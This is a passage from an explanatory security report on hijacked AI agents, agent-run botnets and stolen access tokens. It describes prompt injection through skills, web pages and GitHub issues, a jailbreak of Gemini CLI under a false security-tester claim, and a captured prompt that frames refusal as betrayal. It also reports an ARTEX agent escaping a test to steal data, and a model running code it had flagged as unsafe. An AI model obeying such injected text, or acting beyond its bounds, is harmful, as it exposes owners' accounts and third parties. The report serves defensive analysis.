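There is much less evidence about how broad agents' permissions are. NVIDIA's scanner on ClawHub most often warned that a skill had broader permissions than it needed, and it gave this warning for 9,641 skills. But these are automated judgements about skills, and they don't show what access owners grant when they connect an agent to their mail, or how often they replace the keys they have given it.

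## Reports of agents hijacked or recruited in real attacks

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a botnet made of other people's personal agents. Such a report would have to show that an attacker had taken over agents belonging to many owners and could send them commands. Criminals have, however, infected the computers of OpenClaw users and built at least one botnet in which every infected server runs an AI agent.

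### Attacks on OpenClaw users

The boldest claim about OpenClaw comes from Flare, a security company that monitors criminal forums and chat channels. In *Widespread OpenClaw Exploitation by Multiple Threat Groups*, Cheek (2026) reports that attacks began within 72 hours of OpenClaw becoming popular in late January, and that Flare had confirmed cases of stolen API keys, intercepted messages and infostealer infections.

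In a campaign called ClawHavoc, first seen on 29 January, attackers disguised malware as cryptocurrency tools and other useful skills. The installation instructions listed "prerequisites" that were actually commands to download an infostealer on Macs or a keylogger on Windows. The attackers compromised computers and used the agent mainly as bait. The instructions were addressed to the user, and the malware no longer needed OpenClaw once someone had run the commands.

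Some skills published from early February also gave the attacker lasting remote control of the computer. Anyone who controlled many computers this way would have a botnet and could also direct the agents on them. But Cheek doesn't say how many computers were infected, whether one attacker controlled many of them, or whether anyone gave an order to a hijacked agent. The only large numbers in the article are counts of installations visible on the internet.

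Cheek attributes the attacks to organised groups, mainly because the attacks were fast and well coordinated, and adds that nation states are watching such agents, without naming any. Speed is weak evidence of organisation here, since a single account published 677 of the malicious skills that Antiy CERT traced. Cheek also links ClawHavoc to a software flaw, CVE-2026-25253. According to MITRE (2026), a non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, that flaw is a separate problem, which let an attacker take over OpenClaw when its owner clicked on a malicious link. Updating OpenClaw fixed the flaw but would not have protected anyone who installed a malicious skill.

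MITRE investigated four OpenClaw cases in February, and all four were the work of researchers:

- On 25 January, a researcher reported hundreds of control pages open to the internet, and managed to give an agent orders through its chat window.
- On 26 January, researchers showed that a poisoned skill could run code on the computers of people who installed it. MITRE credits the skill with over 4,000 downloads in an hour.
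- On 1 February, a researcher disclosed the malicious-link flaw.
- On 3 February, the security company HiddenLayer showed that a web page could make an agent plant instructions in its own future prompts. The agent then took new orders from a remote server.

The download count in the second case is unreliable because Jamieson O'Reilly, who made the skill, inflated it to make the skill look popular (Kirk, 2026, *Agents run amok*). Real users did install the skill, but it only contacted O'Reilly's server.

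HiddenLayer's demonstration is the most relevant to botnets because the attacker could keep giving the agent new orders through its prompts, though the attack did not spread or involve a group of victims. MITRE classes prompt injection and the planting of lasting instructions as "demonstrated". Its term for techniques already used in real attacks is "realized", which it applies only to compromised add-ons and to sending data out through an agent's tools.

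### Moltbook's exposed keys

Moltbook put far more agents at risk by including a secret key in the code it sent to every visitor's browser, according to Kirk. Anyone who found the key could open the site's main database without logging in. The database held registered agents' API keys, their owners' names, email addresses and Twitter handles, and private messages that agents had apparently sent one another. At the time, Moltbook claimed to have more than 1.6 million agents, though some were simple spam programs. It fixed the flaw after at least two parties reported it.

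An attacker with an agent's Moltbook key could post as that agent. Kirk's example is a popular agent that suddenly starts promoting a fraudulent cryptocurrency scheme. Someone who had copied all the keys would have controlled an enormous number of accounts on one site, a kind of botnet that would be useful for spam. But a Moltbook key doesn't give access to the owner's email or change the instructions of the agent running on the owner's computer.

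The attacker could have hijacked the agents themselves only by persuading them with text. Papadopoulos and colleagues later tried this on their private copy of Moltbook, and text alone failed. Stolen keys might have helped by letting the attacker write as an agent the recipient already knew, but nobody seems to have tested that. The attacker could also have reached agents through their owners' email addresses, since many agents read their owners' mail. Kirk mentions no sign that anyone misused the data.

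### Agents that worked for the attacker from the start

In August 2026, the security company ThreatDown found the nearest thing to a botnet of agents in an online store of packaged software that a criminal group had left open to the public since May. ThreatDown's *CARBONATO* (2026) describes 4.3 gigabytes of the group's tools, including those for a botnet. The botnet's malware breaks into servers whose owners have left Docker's controls open to the internet, and spreads to other machines it can reach. On each one it installs Hermes Agent, a free program that many people use as a personal agent, without altering its code. It then overwrites the agent's persona file, SOUL.md, with 39 lines of instructions to carry out tasks sent over Telegram, keep itself running and collect credentials.

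This botnet consists of infected machines, each running an agent, and a channel for sending the agents orders, but the attacker installed the agents rather than hijacking ones the victims already had. A newly installed agent has no connection to anyone's mail or calendar, so the attacker gains only what is on the server or within its reach. The method would work even better on a computer whose owner already uses Hermes, because an intruder who could change that one file would take over an agent with all its accounts connected, without installing anything. The group's tools are good evidence of how the botnet works, but not of how many servers it has infected.

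In a case that became public in July, the agent ran on the attacker's side. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses more than 200 session logs, covering 19 March to 21 April 2026, from a Russian-speaking criminal known as "bandcampro". The botnet consisted of eight computers in one dental clinic, each running a small conventional script that checked the attacker's server for commands every five seconds. The attacker managed the server through Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, by typing requests in Russian, for example to check which machines were online. Gemini CLI wrote the code, set up the server and fixed most of the faults. This is one of the best-documented cases because the logs record both the attacker's requests and the agent's actions.

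The six minutes in the title is the time Gemini CLI took to move the botnet to a new server, and Help Net Security's *Russian cybercriminal used jailbroken Gemini CLI to rebuild botnet infrastructure* (2026) also puts the figure in its headline. In TrendAI's timeline, the new server was running after six minutes, but no infected computers had connected to it when the attacker came back from a break. The last of them reconnected two hours and forty minutes after the move began, which is still quick for one person who wrote none of the code. The instructions for rebuilding the whole system fit into three text files totaling about five kilobytes, so other criminals could easily copy it.

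This case differs from the hijacking of personal agents because the attacker was Gemini CLI's user and didn't need to inject instructions from outside. The attacker falsely claimed in the agent's instruction file to be an authorised security tester. The clinic had no agent to hijack, so a sandbox for agents or tokens with narrower permissions would not have helped it, though ordinary security software might have.

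AI companies also have different options in the two situations. Google can close a criminal's account or train its model to refuse. Gemini did refuse to build a program that would spread through a network by itself, and the attacker gave up on the idea. Orders to hijacked personal agents would instead reach the AI company through the accounts of thousands of honest customers. Closing those accounts would cut off the victims, so the company would have to pick out the attacker's text from the rest of their requests.

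Later cases were larger, but the attackers again used their own agents. Acronis' *BOSSAI*, published in November 2026, describes one operator in Taiwan who directed 12 agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Acronis confirmed breaches at universities and emergency services, including thefts of medical data. Commercial models helped to build the system but refused to carry out attacks, so the operator switched to local models modified not to refuse, which were less capable and made many mistakes. In September, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026), a criminal's agents took thousands of other parties' credentials.

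That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that AI agents working together might build a lasting botnet across the whole internet within six to twelve months. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, collected reactions from security specialists, several of whom thought this far-fetched. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, called an AI swarm's need for models and computing power "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The swarm's operator must either use a commercial model, whose provider can cut off access, or pay for hardware.

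The argument fits BOSSAI well, since its operator ran into both limits. It applies less to hijacked personal agents. The AI companies could still intervene, but the attacker would have no computing bill because the agents' owners already pay for the models.

### Attackers in search of language models

Criminals can also avoid paying for a model by using a stranger's. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec ran a honeypot, a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. An attacker's program connected to it and sent the complete instructions meant for a real model. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the instructions described about 74 tools for scanning the internet, breaking into websites, stealing credentials and managing botnets. They told the model to work through up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for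 approval. One part presented the theft of passwords and keys as routine software development. Another part, described in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026), cast the model as a fictional companion devoted to the operator and treated any refusal as a betrayal.

The program was looking for exposed models, the gateways through which companies reach paid models, and MCP servers. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes it as "recruiting other agents", but Symantec's evidence doesn't support that. A model on its own has no access to its owner's mail or files, so an attacker who takes it over gains free computing and some anonymity. MCP servers are a partial exception, because they may connect to somebody's data.

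There is also no confirmed victim. The honeypot didn't run any of the tools, so the captured instructions are evidence of what the attackers intended, not what they achieved. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most were scans or attempts to use stolen keys, and the requests can't all be attributed to this program.

Other decoys show that such takeovers are fairly common. Between March and May 2026, Zenity Labs caught three separate operators using its decoy models to power hacking tools, and Sysdig observed another in June. SecurityWeek's *LLMs Hijacked, Monetized in ‘Operation Bizarre Bazaar’* reports that one group hijacks exposed models and resells the access. A decoy described in Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* received over 113,000 requests in a month, and 175 attempts to take over the model in the final week. Some visitors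 searched for the rules files of the coding assistant Cursor, and Kaspersky regards such a search as the usual first step in attacking an agent. These searches suggest interest in agents but don't show that anyone took control of one.

Attackers have also altered AI systems to capture credentials. In August, Microsoft (2026) described an intrusion into RAGFlow, a program that lets language models answer questions from a company's documents. The attackers added code that could intercept new keys for AI providers as administrators entered them. If an owner had replaced a stolen key without finding this code, the attackers could have taken the replacement too.

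### Whether the weaknesses are new

Symantec's researchers considered none of the techniques in the captured instructions novel. Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues at IBM (2026) similarly argue in *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* that many weaknesses in agents are "not fundamentally novel" and belong to types long found in software. They base this on tests in 2025, in which they tried to break into two commercial products with the makers' cooperation.

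The first product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes repairs. Anyone allowed to file a report could hide instructions in it, because the assistant read the raw text, including parts that GitHub doesn't display to people. To trigger the attack, the project's owner only had to ask the assistant to look at the report. The assistant could run only commands on an approved list, but some of those could start other commands. The testers used this to gain remote control of the machine, from which they could reach copies of other projects' code.

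The second product let customers build their own chatbots and ran any code they supplied with very few restrictions. When the testers asked the model for code that would give them remote control, it identified the code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. Data from one session sometimes remained for the next, so one customer might have seen another's files.

Weak input checks, excessive permissions and poor isolation are old problems, and most of the remedies that Eykholt and colleagues recommend are also old: sandboxes, narrow permissions, limits on outgoing connections, and logs. Similarly, Sabin (2026) writes in *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* that attacking agents can overwhelm defences simply by using known methods faster.

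MITRE disagrees, writing that systems like OpenClaw open "entirely new" routes of attack. An attacker may not need a programming error if they can manipulate an agent into using its normal features for the attack. Kirk takes a middle position. The mistake that exposed Moltbook's database was elementary, but Kirk worries more about the access that people give their agents. Security engineers normally follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access it needs for its task. Kirk quotes O'Reilly as saying that breaking this principle is "the agent's entire value proposition".

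Eykholt and colleagues concede much of this. They describe agents as "controllable insiders", and found that the GitHub assistant's monitoring system missed their attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service. They also reviewed OpenClaw's code from February 2026 and found that an injected instruction could in theory make the agent rewrite its own settings and switch off its protections. They attribute this to letting a program act with its user's full powers. An update can't remove the risk without also reducing what the agent can do.

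The disagreement is therefore mostly about emphasis, but the weaknesses need different defenses. Developers can completely fix an open control page or a key left in a website's code, but they have no complete fix for a model that follows instructions in text from strangers, so they have to limit what it can do when that happens. The real attacks so far support the IBM team's view, since nearly all relied on malicious downloads, unprotected servers or stolen keys. Personal agents have been controlled through text alone mainly in researchers' demonstrations.

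### What incident reports miss

Investigators have no reliable way to find a botnet of hijacked agents, so the lack of a reported one doesn't show that none exists. ThreatDown discovered CARBONATO because the criminals had left their files open to the public. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes a campaign against an estimated 62 organisations that was discovered in a similar way. More careful criminals would have stayed hidden. Honeypots attract people who scan the internet for open servers, but they miss attacks sent through malicious emails or skills, because a decoy model has no inbox and doesn't install skills.

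Owners are unlikely to fill the gap. A hijacked agent can go on doing its normal work, and any email it sends for an attacker comes from the owner's real account. Even professionals often lack the records to reconstruct what happened, and few home users will have better ones. Darktrace, a network monitoring company, found a cryptocurrency miner on a customer's AI gateway but could not confirm how the miner had started, because it had no logs from the machine itself. Eykholt and colleagues found that even commercial products did not always log agents' internal steps.

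Companies also choose what to publish. Most of these reports come from security vendors, which have a reason to make an attack sound new or widespread. Flare's article, for example, ends with an offer of a free trial. AI companies and the operators of skill registries could see much more, such as the same suspicious text arriving through thousands of customers' agents, but they may prefer not to publicise it. MITRE's database for sharing AI incidents depends on organisations choosing to report them. Microsoft's August report is more useful than most because it separates what its staff observed from what they inferred.

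The lack of reports is fairly good evidence against a large, noisy botnet of personal agents, but much weaker evidence against a quiet one. If hijacked agents flooded a large website with traffic, as Mirai's cameras did, the target would notice within minutes and investigators would start tracing the source. A botnet that only read mail and copied tokens would give outsiders no such clear signal.

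## Reports of stolen tokens used across many victims

In most well-documented token thefts, the attacker broke into one company that stored credentials for many customers, then used those credentials against the customers.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat product that companies use to talk to visitors on their websites. In 2025 its owner, Salesloft, stored OAuth tokens that gave Drift access to customers' accounts at other services, mainly Salesforce, where many companies keep their sales and support records. Salesloft later traced the theft of these tokens to an intruder who got into its GitHub account between March and June and then into Drift's cloud servers.

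*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the first known use of the tokens to 8 August. Over the next ten days the attacker exported large amounts of data, including user lists, sales records and support cases, from many companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Larsen and colleagues, who work for Google, believe the attacker mainly wanted these credentials. News reports put the number of potentially affected organisations at more than 700, which probably includes some whose tokens the attacker held but never used.

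On 20 August, 12 days after the first known use of the stolen tokens, Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens. The last known use was on 18 August, so the attacker may already have finished.

The clean-up on 20 August also seems to have missed some tokens. Salesloft had said that customers who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google accounts. Google then cancelled those tokens, nearly three weeks after the attacker had used them. The attacker could reach only the mail accounts connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same companies.

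Cancelling Drift's tokens did not disable the passwords and keys in the exported data. Larsen and colleagues told customers to search their own Salesforce records for such secrets and replace any they found. A support case from years earlier might contain a cloud key that still worked, and only the customer could find and cancel it.

### Context.ai and Vercel

The theft at Context.ai is closer to the case of a personal agent, because the tokens came from individuals who had given the company's consumer AI product, AI Office Suite, access to their own Google accounts. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, signed up with a work account and, according to Context.ai, chose "Allow All" when asked for permissions. Vercel itself was not a customer.

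Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) traces the attack to February 2026, when a Context.ai employee downloaded cheats for the game Roblox and infected a computer with an infostealer. An earlier version dated the break-in to June 2024, but Trend Micro corrected this after Context.ai published its own account. In March the attacker used the stolen credentials to enter Context.ai's cloud servers and copied the tokens of AI Office Suite users. Context.ai noticed and shut out the intruder that month, but it didn't discover the token theft until Vercel investigated.

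The Vercel employee's token gave the attacker access to that person's Google account. From there the attacker reached Vercel's internal systems, though Vercel had not disclosed how when Trend Micro wrote about the attack. The attacker then began to read customers' environment variables, which are settings that a hosting company passes to a customer's program when it runs. Developers often keep API keys and database passwords in them. Customers could mark a variable as sensitive to restrict access to it even inside Vercel, but this option was off by default, and the attacker seems to have obtained only unmarked variables.

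Trend Micro's timeline doesn't show when the employee's token was cancelled. At least 19 days passed between the token's first use in March and Vercel's public warning on 19 April. Google removed Context.ai's browser extension from its store on 27 March, according to Securonix's *Vercel April 2026 Security Breach* (2026). Such a removal doesn't by itself cancel the access that users have already granted.

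On 10 April OpenAI told Andrey Zagoruiko, a Vercel customer, that one of his API keys had leaked. He later wrote on X that the key had never existed outside Vercel. If he is right, a key stored with Vercel had already leaked nine days before the company told customers to replace their keys. Trend Micro rightly treats this as a single unconfirmed report.

The extent of the damage is hard to measure. Vercel said a limited subset of customers was affected, and by 24 April it had found a few more affected accounts, according to VPNCentral's *Vercel confirms breach after Context.ai compromise exposed some customer secrets* (2026). It had also found compromised accounts that seemed to have been breached some other way. Someone offered to sell what they said was Vercel's data and reportedly demanded a ransom of two million dollars, but nobody has verified the seller's claims. Trend Micro estimates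 that a typical project has 10 to 30 variables, so even a few hundred projects could have exposed several thousand credentials.

Guillermo Rauch, Vercel's chief executive, strongly suspected that the attackers had used AI, because they moved quickly and understood Vercel's systems well. A skilled person using ordinary scripts might also have been that fast and well informed.

### Cline's failed rotation

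Cline, which makes one of the coding assistants in the HalluSquatting tests, lost a credential through its own AI agent. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how this happened.

On 21 December 2025, Cline set up an agent, running on Claude, to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the temporary machine where it worked, so an attacker could get it to run code by putting instructions in a report's title. The agent had few permissions and couldn't change Cline's source code. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the process that released new versions each night, and that process had access to the tokens for publishing Cline's software. An attacker could plant altered files in the store and wait for the release process to load them.

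The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness to Cline on 1 January 2026. Cline did nothing about it until Khan published the details on 9 February. It then removed the agent within half an hour and began to replace its tokens. It replaced those for two stores that distribute its editor extensions, but for npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages, someone at Cline deleted the wrong token. They then checked npm's management page for the organisation, which showed no active tokens, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

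Eight days later, somebody used that token to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program. The only change was an instruction to install OpenClaw as well. Cline published a corrected version and revoked the token about eight hours later. By then, people and automated systems had downloaded the altered version about 4,000 times, according to outside counts.

Cline considers the harm low because OpenClaw is legitimate software. This is partly right, since an agent that nobody has set up has no accounts to misuse, but the attacker could have used the same token to publish an infostealer just as easily. Cline compared every release since 21 December with its source code and found no other unauthorised version.

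This is one of the few known cases in which prompt injection apparently led to a real theft of credentials. The post-mortem explains how an injection could have exposed the token but doesn't reproduce the injected message, so the evidence for that step is weaker than for the failed rotation. Unlike the tokens stolen from Drift and Context.ai, this one gave no access to any customer's account, but thousands of computers would install whatever its holder published.

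### Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through stolen tokens

In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud used stolen npm tokens to spread by itself. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the developer's computer for credentials. If it found a token for publishing on npm, it published infected versions of that developer's other packages, which could then infect anyone who installed them. The worm also posted stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories, where other criminals could find them. GitHub, which owns npm, removed more than 500 infected packages. In November, a second version of the worm infected hundreds more.

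Shai-Hulud spread through stolen publishing tokens and did not involve AI agents. A registry accepts a new package from anyone with a valid token, whereas AgentWorm needed a language model to cooperate at every step, and the models sometimes refused. How far Shai-Hulud could spread depended on how many developers had a publishing token on their computers and how many other people used their packages.

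GitHub responded by shortening the life of npm tokens. New tokens that allow publishing now expire after seven days by default and 90 days at most. In December 2025 GitHub cancelled all tokens of an older type that never expired. Cline's token must have been valid for longer than the new default, because a seven-day token that existed on 9 February would have expired by the 16th, the day before somebody used it. Shorter expiry would protect much less against Shai-Hulud itself, which could use a token as soon as it found one.

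Related attacks continued in 2026. Read and McCarthy (2026) report in *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* that a campaign known as Mini Shai-Hulud hit Lightning AI, a platform for building AI models. In October, Lightning AI disclosed another incident, which it attributed to an attacker who had gained access to credentials. It isn't clear whether the first attack led to the second.

### The breaches of autumn 2026

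At least nine companies serving AI developers, including Lightning AI, disclosed break-ins that October. Read and McCarthy group them because all the public reports describe intruders searching for stored environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models. In *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, McCarthy and Ramati (2026) count another twenty related incidents by 23 November. All three researchers work for Wiz, which sells cloud security and helps companies after break-ins, so they have a commercial interest in the trend, but the affected companies' own notices confirm many of the details.

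The incidents don't seem to be the work of one group. Several of the companies reported signs of an attack by a "swarm" of agents, and McCarthy and Ramati found that many attackers were using ARTEX, a free program whose AI agents look for weaknesses and exploit them. But ARTEX has hundreds of modified copies and many unrelated users. One of those users was a security researcher rather than a criminal. On 30 October WorkOS, which sells log-in systems, noticed that somebody had taken records in bulk from an internal sales tool. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), the researcher then came forward and explained that an agent running ARTEX had escaped from a test. It had found the tool on the open internet and got in with an easily guessed credential. WorkOS lists contact details and customer conversations among the exposed data, but no customer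 tokens.

The worst failure of rotation was at Zeabur, a small hosting platform. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an attacker used Zeabur's leaked credentials on 14 and 15 October to read about 3.2 million environment variables from 321,810 accounts. Zeabur's administrator tokens never expired, and nobody had changed them since January 2024. The company had replaced other credentials after a break-in in August but overlooked these. It is now closing down because of the October breach.

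Something similar happened with LiteLLM, a program that many companies use as a gateway to AI models. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that attackers used a leaked master key that nobody had revoked to steal GitHub tokens, then published a malicious version of the program that stole its users' credentials. Heaton also reports that between 9 September and 7 October, someone used a program's stolen log-in to copy internal data at the database service TiDB Cloud, including customers' encrypted API keys.

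In some cases, access passed through more than one company. Fireworks, which runs AI models for other businesses, lost customers' secrets and billing data in a breach it discovered on 6 October. On 24 October, another intruder reached its development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that the breaches also affected some customers of Notion, which used Fireworks as a supplier. Those customers may never have heard of Fireworks, just as Vercel's customers had no dealings with Context.ai.

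An attacker can exploit this kind of trust even when the supplier holds no customer tokens. Customers of Qubole, a data-processing service, had set up their Amazon cloud accounts to accept requests from Qubole's account. Between 14 and 26 October, someone with Qubole's credentials used this arrangement to enter several customers' accounts, where they copied stored data and tested any other credentials they found. Morrow, Johnstone and Read, who helped to investigate the case, describe it in *Trusted by Default* (2026).

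### What the customers had to do

Customers of the breached companies had to replace their own keys, often before anyone could tell them whether an attacker had taken the keys. Railway, another hosting platform, is a well-documented example. According to *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026), the attack began at 07:28 UTC on 20 October, and Railway's engineers noticed the intruder six and a half hours later. Railway published its first notice about 31 hours after that. In *Security Disclosure*, Cooper (2026) told all users to replace every variable they had stored, while Railway stopped them from releasing new versions of their software. The final report found that the attacker had decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000, so the request was only a precaution for the rest.

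Railway also asked AI providers to revoke all the affected keys. This was sensible because a provider can cancel a key within minutes, without waiting for its owner to read an email. The request evidently didn't stop all the misuse. TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000* puts the cost of unauthorised AI use on the stolen keys at about $740,000. Read and McCarthy also mention an alleged theft of about $371,000 in cryptocurrency through keys that customers had stored at Railway.

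Northflank, a competitor, went further on 30 October and told customers to assume that attackers had decrypted all their variables. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that some customers had already seen strangers using their AI keys.

OpenCode, which makes a coding assistant, had a narrower breach. Its optional Console service stores a team's AI keys so that members can use the models without seeing the keys. An intruder may have obtained the keys of 1.4% of Console's users in mid-October. The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026) notes that deleting a key from Console doesn't revoke it with the AI provider. A spending limit in Console doesn't help either, because the thief's requests never pass through Console. Users reported losses of $168 to $1,700, though OpenCode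 has not confirmed that anyone used the keys. People who kept their keys only in OpenCode's program on their own computers were unaffected.

### How quickly attackers use what they steal

The most detailed evidence on speed comes from two business customers' keys that Read and McCarthy traced to one of the autumn breaches. Within 30 minutes of the reported theft, somebody tested both keys in a one-minute sweep that covered several organisations. Requests for Claude Fable 5.1 failed, but subsequent requests for Opus 5.5 worked. For the next few days, a small program made 14 to 120 requests a day with each key, apparently just to check that the key was still valid.

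Heavy use of one key began four days later. The attacker tried models from many companies to see which ones the key could use, then made about 800,000 requests in 30 hours, of which roughly 90% succeeded. The misuse ended when somebody dealt with the key. Cancelling it in the roughly four days between the first test and the heavy use would have prevented nearly all of the cost, but the only signs during that time were a handful of requests a day on a key that the customer normally used heavily. Two keys are too few to show how thieves usually behave, although the sweep across several organisations suggests that at least the testing was routine.

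Google's investigators described a faster theft in September, in which agents took thousands of credentials in under six hours. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* that the attacker had first broken into an organisation's cloud servers and built the agent system there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and written instructions for the agents. The agents scanned for targets, collected credentials, fixed technical faults and changed internet addresses without a person's help. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own servers.

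The six hours therefore don't cover the whole attack, and Google said it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack in real use. Still, a company that takes 12 days to cancel its tokens, as Salesloft did, can't keep up with thieves who work that fast. Whether shorter token lifetimes would help depends on how long the tokens would otherwise last.

Agents also make it easy to look for credentials that people have published by mistake. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who used ARTEX to search GitHub for the secrets of OAuth applications. Such a secret identifies a program rather than a user, so an attacker who has it can pose as the program and do whatever an organisation has allowed that program to do in its systems. Agents also carried out the next steps inside the victims' organisations.

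McCarthy and Ramati followed one such attacker from late October to mid-November and linked the attacker, with varying confidence, to activity at more than a dozen organisations. The attacker's agents tried stolen credentials, open storage, sign-up pages and log-in systems at the same time, and used over 220 internet addresses against a single target. Most attempts failed. In one that succeeded, the attacker used stolen credentials to get into a company's private code projects, then used its automatic build system to reach its cloud account and copy more secrets. Meanwhile, the attacker used a token taken from one application to collect every other program's token on the same machine. One of those tokens led to full control of the company's group of servers.

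These agents were fast but made little effort to hide. They labelled their work "pentest" and numbered their tasks, so a defender who was watching could have spotted them. Blocking their IP addresses would have helped little, because nearly every request came from a new one. Some attackers were also careless about their own security. ARTEX's control page was open to the internet by default, often with a default password, the same mistake that let Mirai take over cameras.

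### Why token stores attract attackers

An attacker can get far more from one break-in at a company that stores credentials for many customers than from infecting one computer. The infostealers behind the collection that Okta examined had to infect thousands of computers one at a time, whereas a single intrusion at Zeabur exposed variables from over 300,000 accounts. Not all of those variables were secrets, but the attacker needed only one set of credentials to read them.

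Such a company can't easily make its stored credentials useless to a thief. A program that works while its user is away needs the user's credentials in a form it can use. OAuth has refresh tokens for the same reason. Railway encrypted its customers' variables, but its systems had to decrypt them to run the customers' programs, and the intruder obtained decrypted values too. Encryption helps more if an attacker gets only a copy of the database.

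A request made with a stolen token may also look much like a normal one. Salesforce's customers had approved Drift to read their records, and Salesforce expected it to do so. At a small company, perhaps nobody remembers approving the connection.

These thefts are also overrepresented in public reports, because a hosting company that loses thousands of customers' keys has to warn those customers, while most thefts from home computers go unreported. The cases are strong evidence that token stores are dangerous, but we can't tell from them what share of all stolen tokens came from such stores.

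OpenClaw normally keeps credentials on each owner's machine, so it has no central store of this kind. An attacker would have to reach the owners one by one, or through something they share, such as a popular skill. But owners who run it on a hosting platform may have put its keys in the platform's settings, where a break-in at the platform would expose those keys too.

Services that run agents for their customers face a harder choice, because a vault like Anthropic's protects keys from a hijacked agent but puts many customers' keys in one company's care. That company will usually guard the keys better than someone who keeps them in a plain-text file at home. It can also act for all its customers at once. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled Drift's Salesforce tokens in a single day, whereas the owners of thousands of separate OpenClaw installations would each have to discover the theft and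 cancel their own tokens.

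## Analysis of token lifetime: how long stolen access lasts

A stolen token works until it expires or somebody revokes it. An owner who doesn't know about the theft won't revoke the token, so the thief keeps access until it expires.

Microsoft's access tokens last only an hour by default, and so do most of Google's. But a thief who copies an agent's files usually gets the refresh token too, and can use it to get new access tokens. A Microsoft refresh token normally lasts 90 days, but each exchange also returns a new refresh token, so the thief can keep renewing access after that.

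An access token's one-hour lifetime matters more once somebody has cancelled the refresh token, because a thief may still be able to use an access token they already have. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy*, which covers software used by the department's staff, rules out longer access tokens for this reason. If someone stole an eight-hour token, the department could not end the session until the token expired.

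OAuth doesn't require refresh tokens to last for months. The standard has no rule on when they expire and describes them only as "typically long-lasting" (Watson, 2026, *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration*). For companies that issue their own tokens, Google Cloud's *Antipattern* suggests lifetimes of about 30 minutes for access tokens and 24 hours for refresh tokens.

### Why unattended agents get lasting credentials

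When a refresh token stops working, only the owner can replace it, by signing in and clicking "Allow" again. Until then, an agent that summarises the owner's mail every morning can't read it. Watson expects lapsed access to be most disruptive for users of programs that work in the background with a calendar or inbox, as personal agents do.

Google issues short-lived refresh tokens in one situation, when someone connects an agent to Gmail through a project they registered with Google themselves and the project's status is "Testing". Those tokens expire after seven days. Signing in every week would protect a mailbox quite well, but an owner who tires of it has a strong incentive to change the status.

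Companies can also make staff sign in to Google's cloud services again every 1 to 24 hours. Google warns developers that a server program that uses a person's credentials will then fail, because nobody is there to sign in. It tells them to use service accounts instead, which belong to a program and need no user's consent. Service accounts suit company software better than a personal agent, whose job is to act as its owner.

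Watson, who works at Google, proposes a less disruptive form of expiry in a draft standard from May 2026. The service would tell the program how long the owner's permission will last, and the program could ask for a renewal before that permission expires. Suppose an owner grants access for ten days and the program must exchange its refresh token at least once a week. An exchange on day 7 would return a token valid for three more days, so access would still end on day 10. A personal agent could ask for the renewal in its normal chat with the owner, but a hijacked agent could ask too.

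### When each provider ends access

An idle limit ends a token after a set period without use. An absolute limit ends access a fixed time after the owner approved it, however often the program has used it. Spotify's *Introducing refresh token expiration* (2026) announced an absolute limit of six months, which isn't extended by exchanging the refresh token for new access tokens.

Idle limits are more common. They remove forgotten tokens but do little against theft, because an agent that uses its Google token every night also keeps it valid for a thief.

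| Credential | If nobody uses it | Fixed expiry | If the owner changes their password | If the owner revokes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google refresh token | Ends after 6 months | Usually none | Ends only if it covers Gmail | Ends |
| Microsoft refresh token | Ends after 90 days | None for the connection by default | Depends on the sign-in and the program | Ends |
| GitHub OAuth app token | Ends after 1 year | None | Not listed as ending it | Ends |
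| GitHub personal access token | Ends after 1 year | Optional | Not listed as ending it | Ends |
| Anthropic API key | No limit listed | Chosen at creation, from 3 hours to never | Not listed as ending it | Ends |

Unified.to's *Why Google OAuth Returns* (2026) summarises Google's documentation on the conditions under which tokens stop working. These conditions have changed little since 2019, when *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* listed the same six-month idle limit and password rule.

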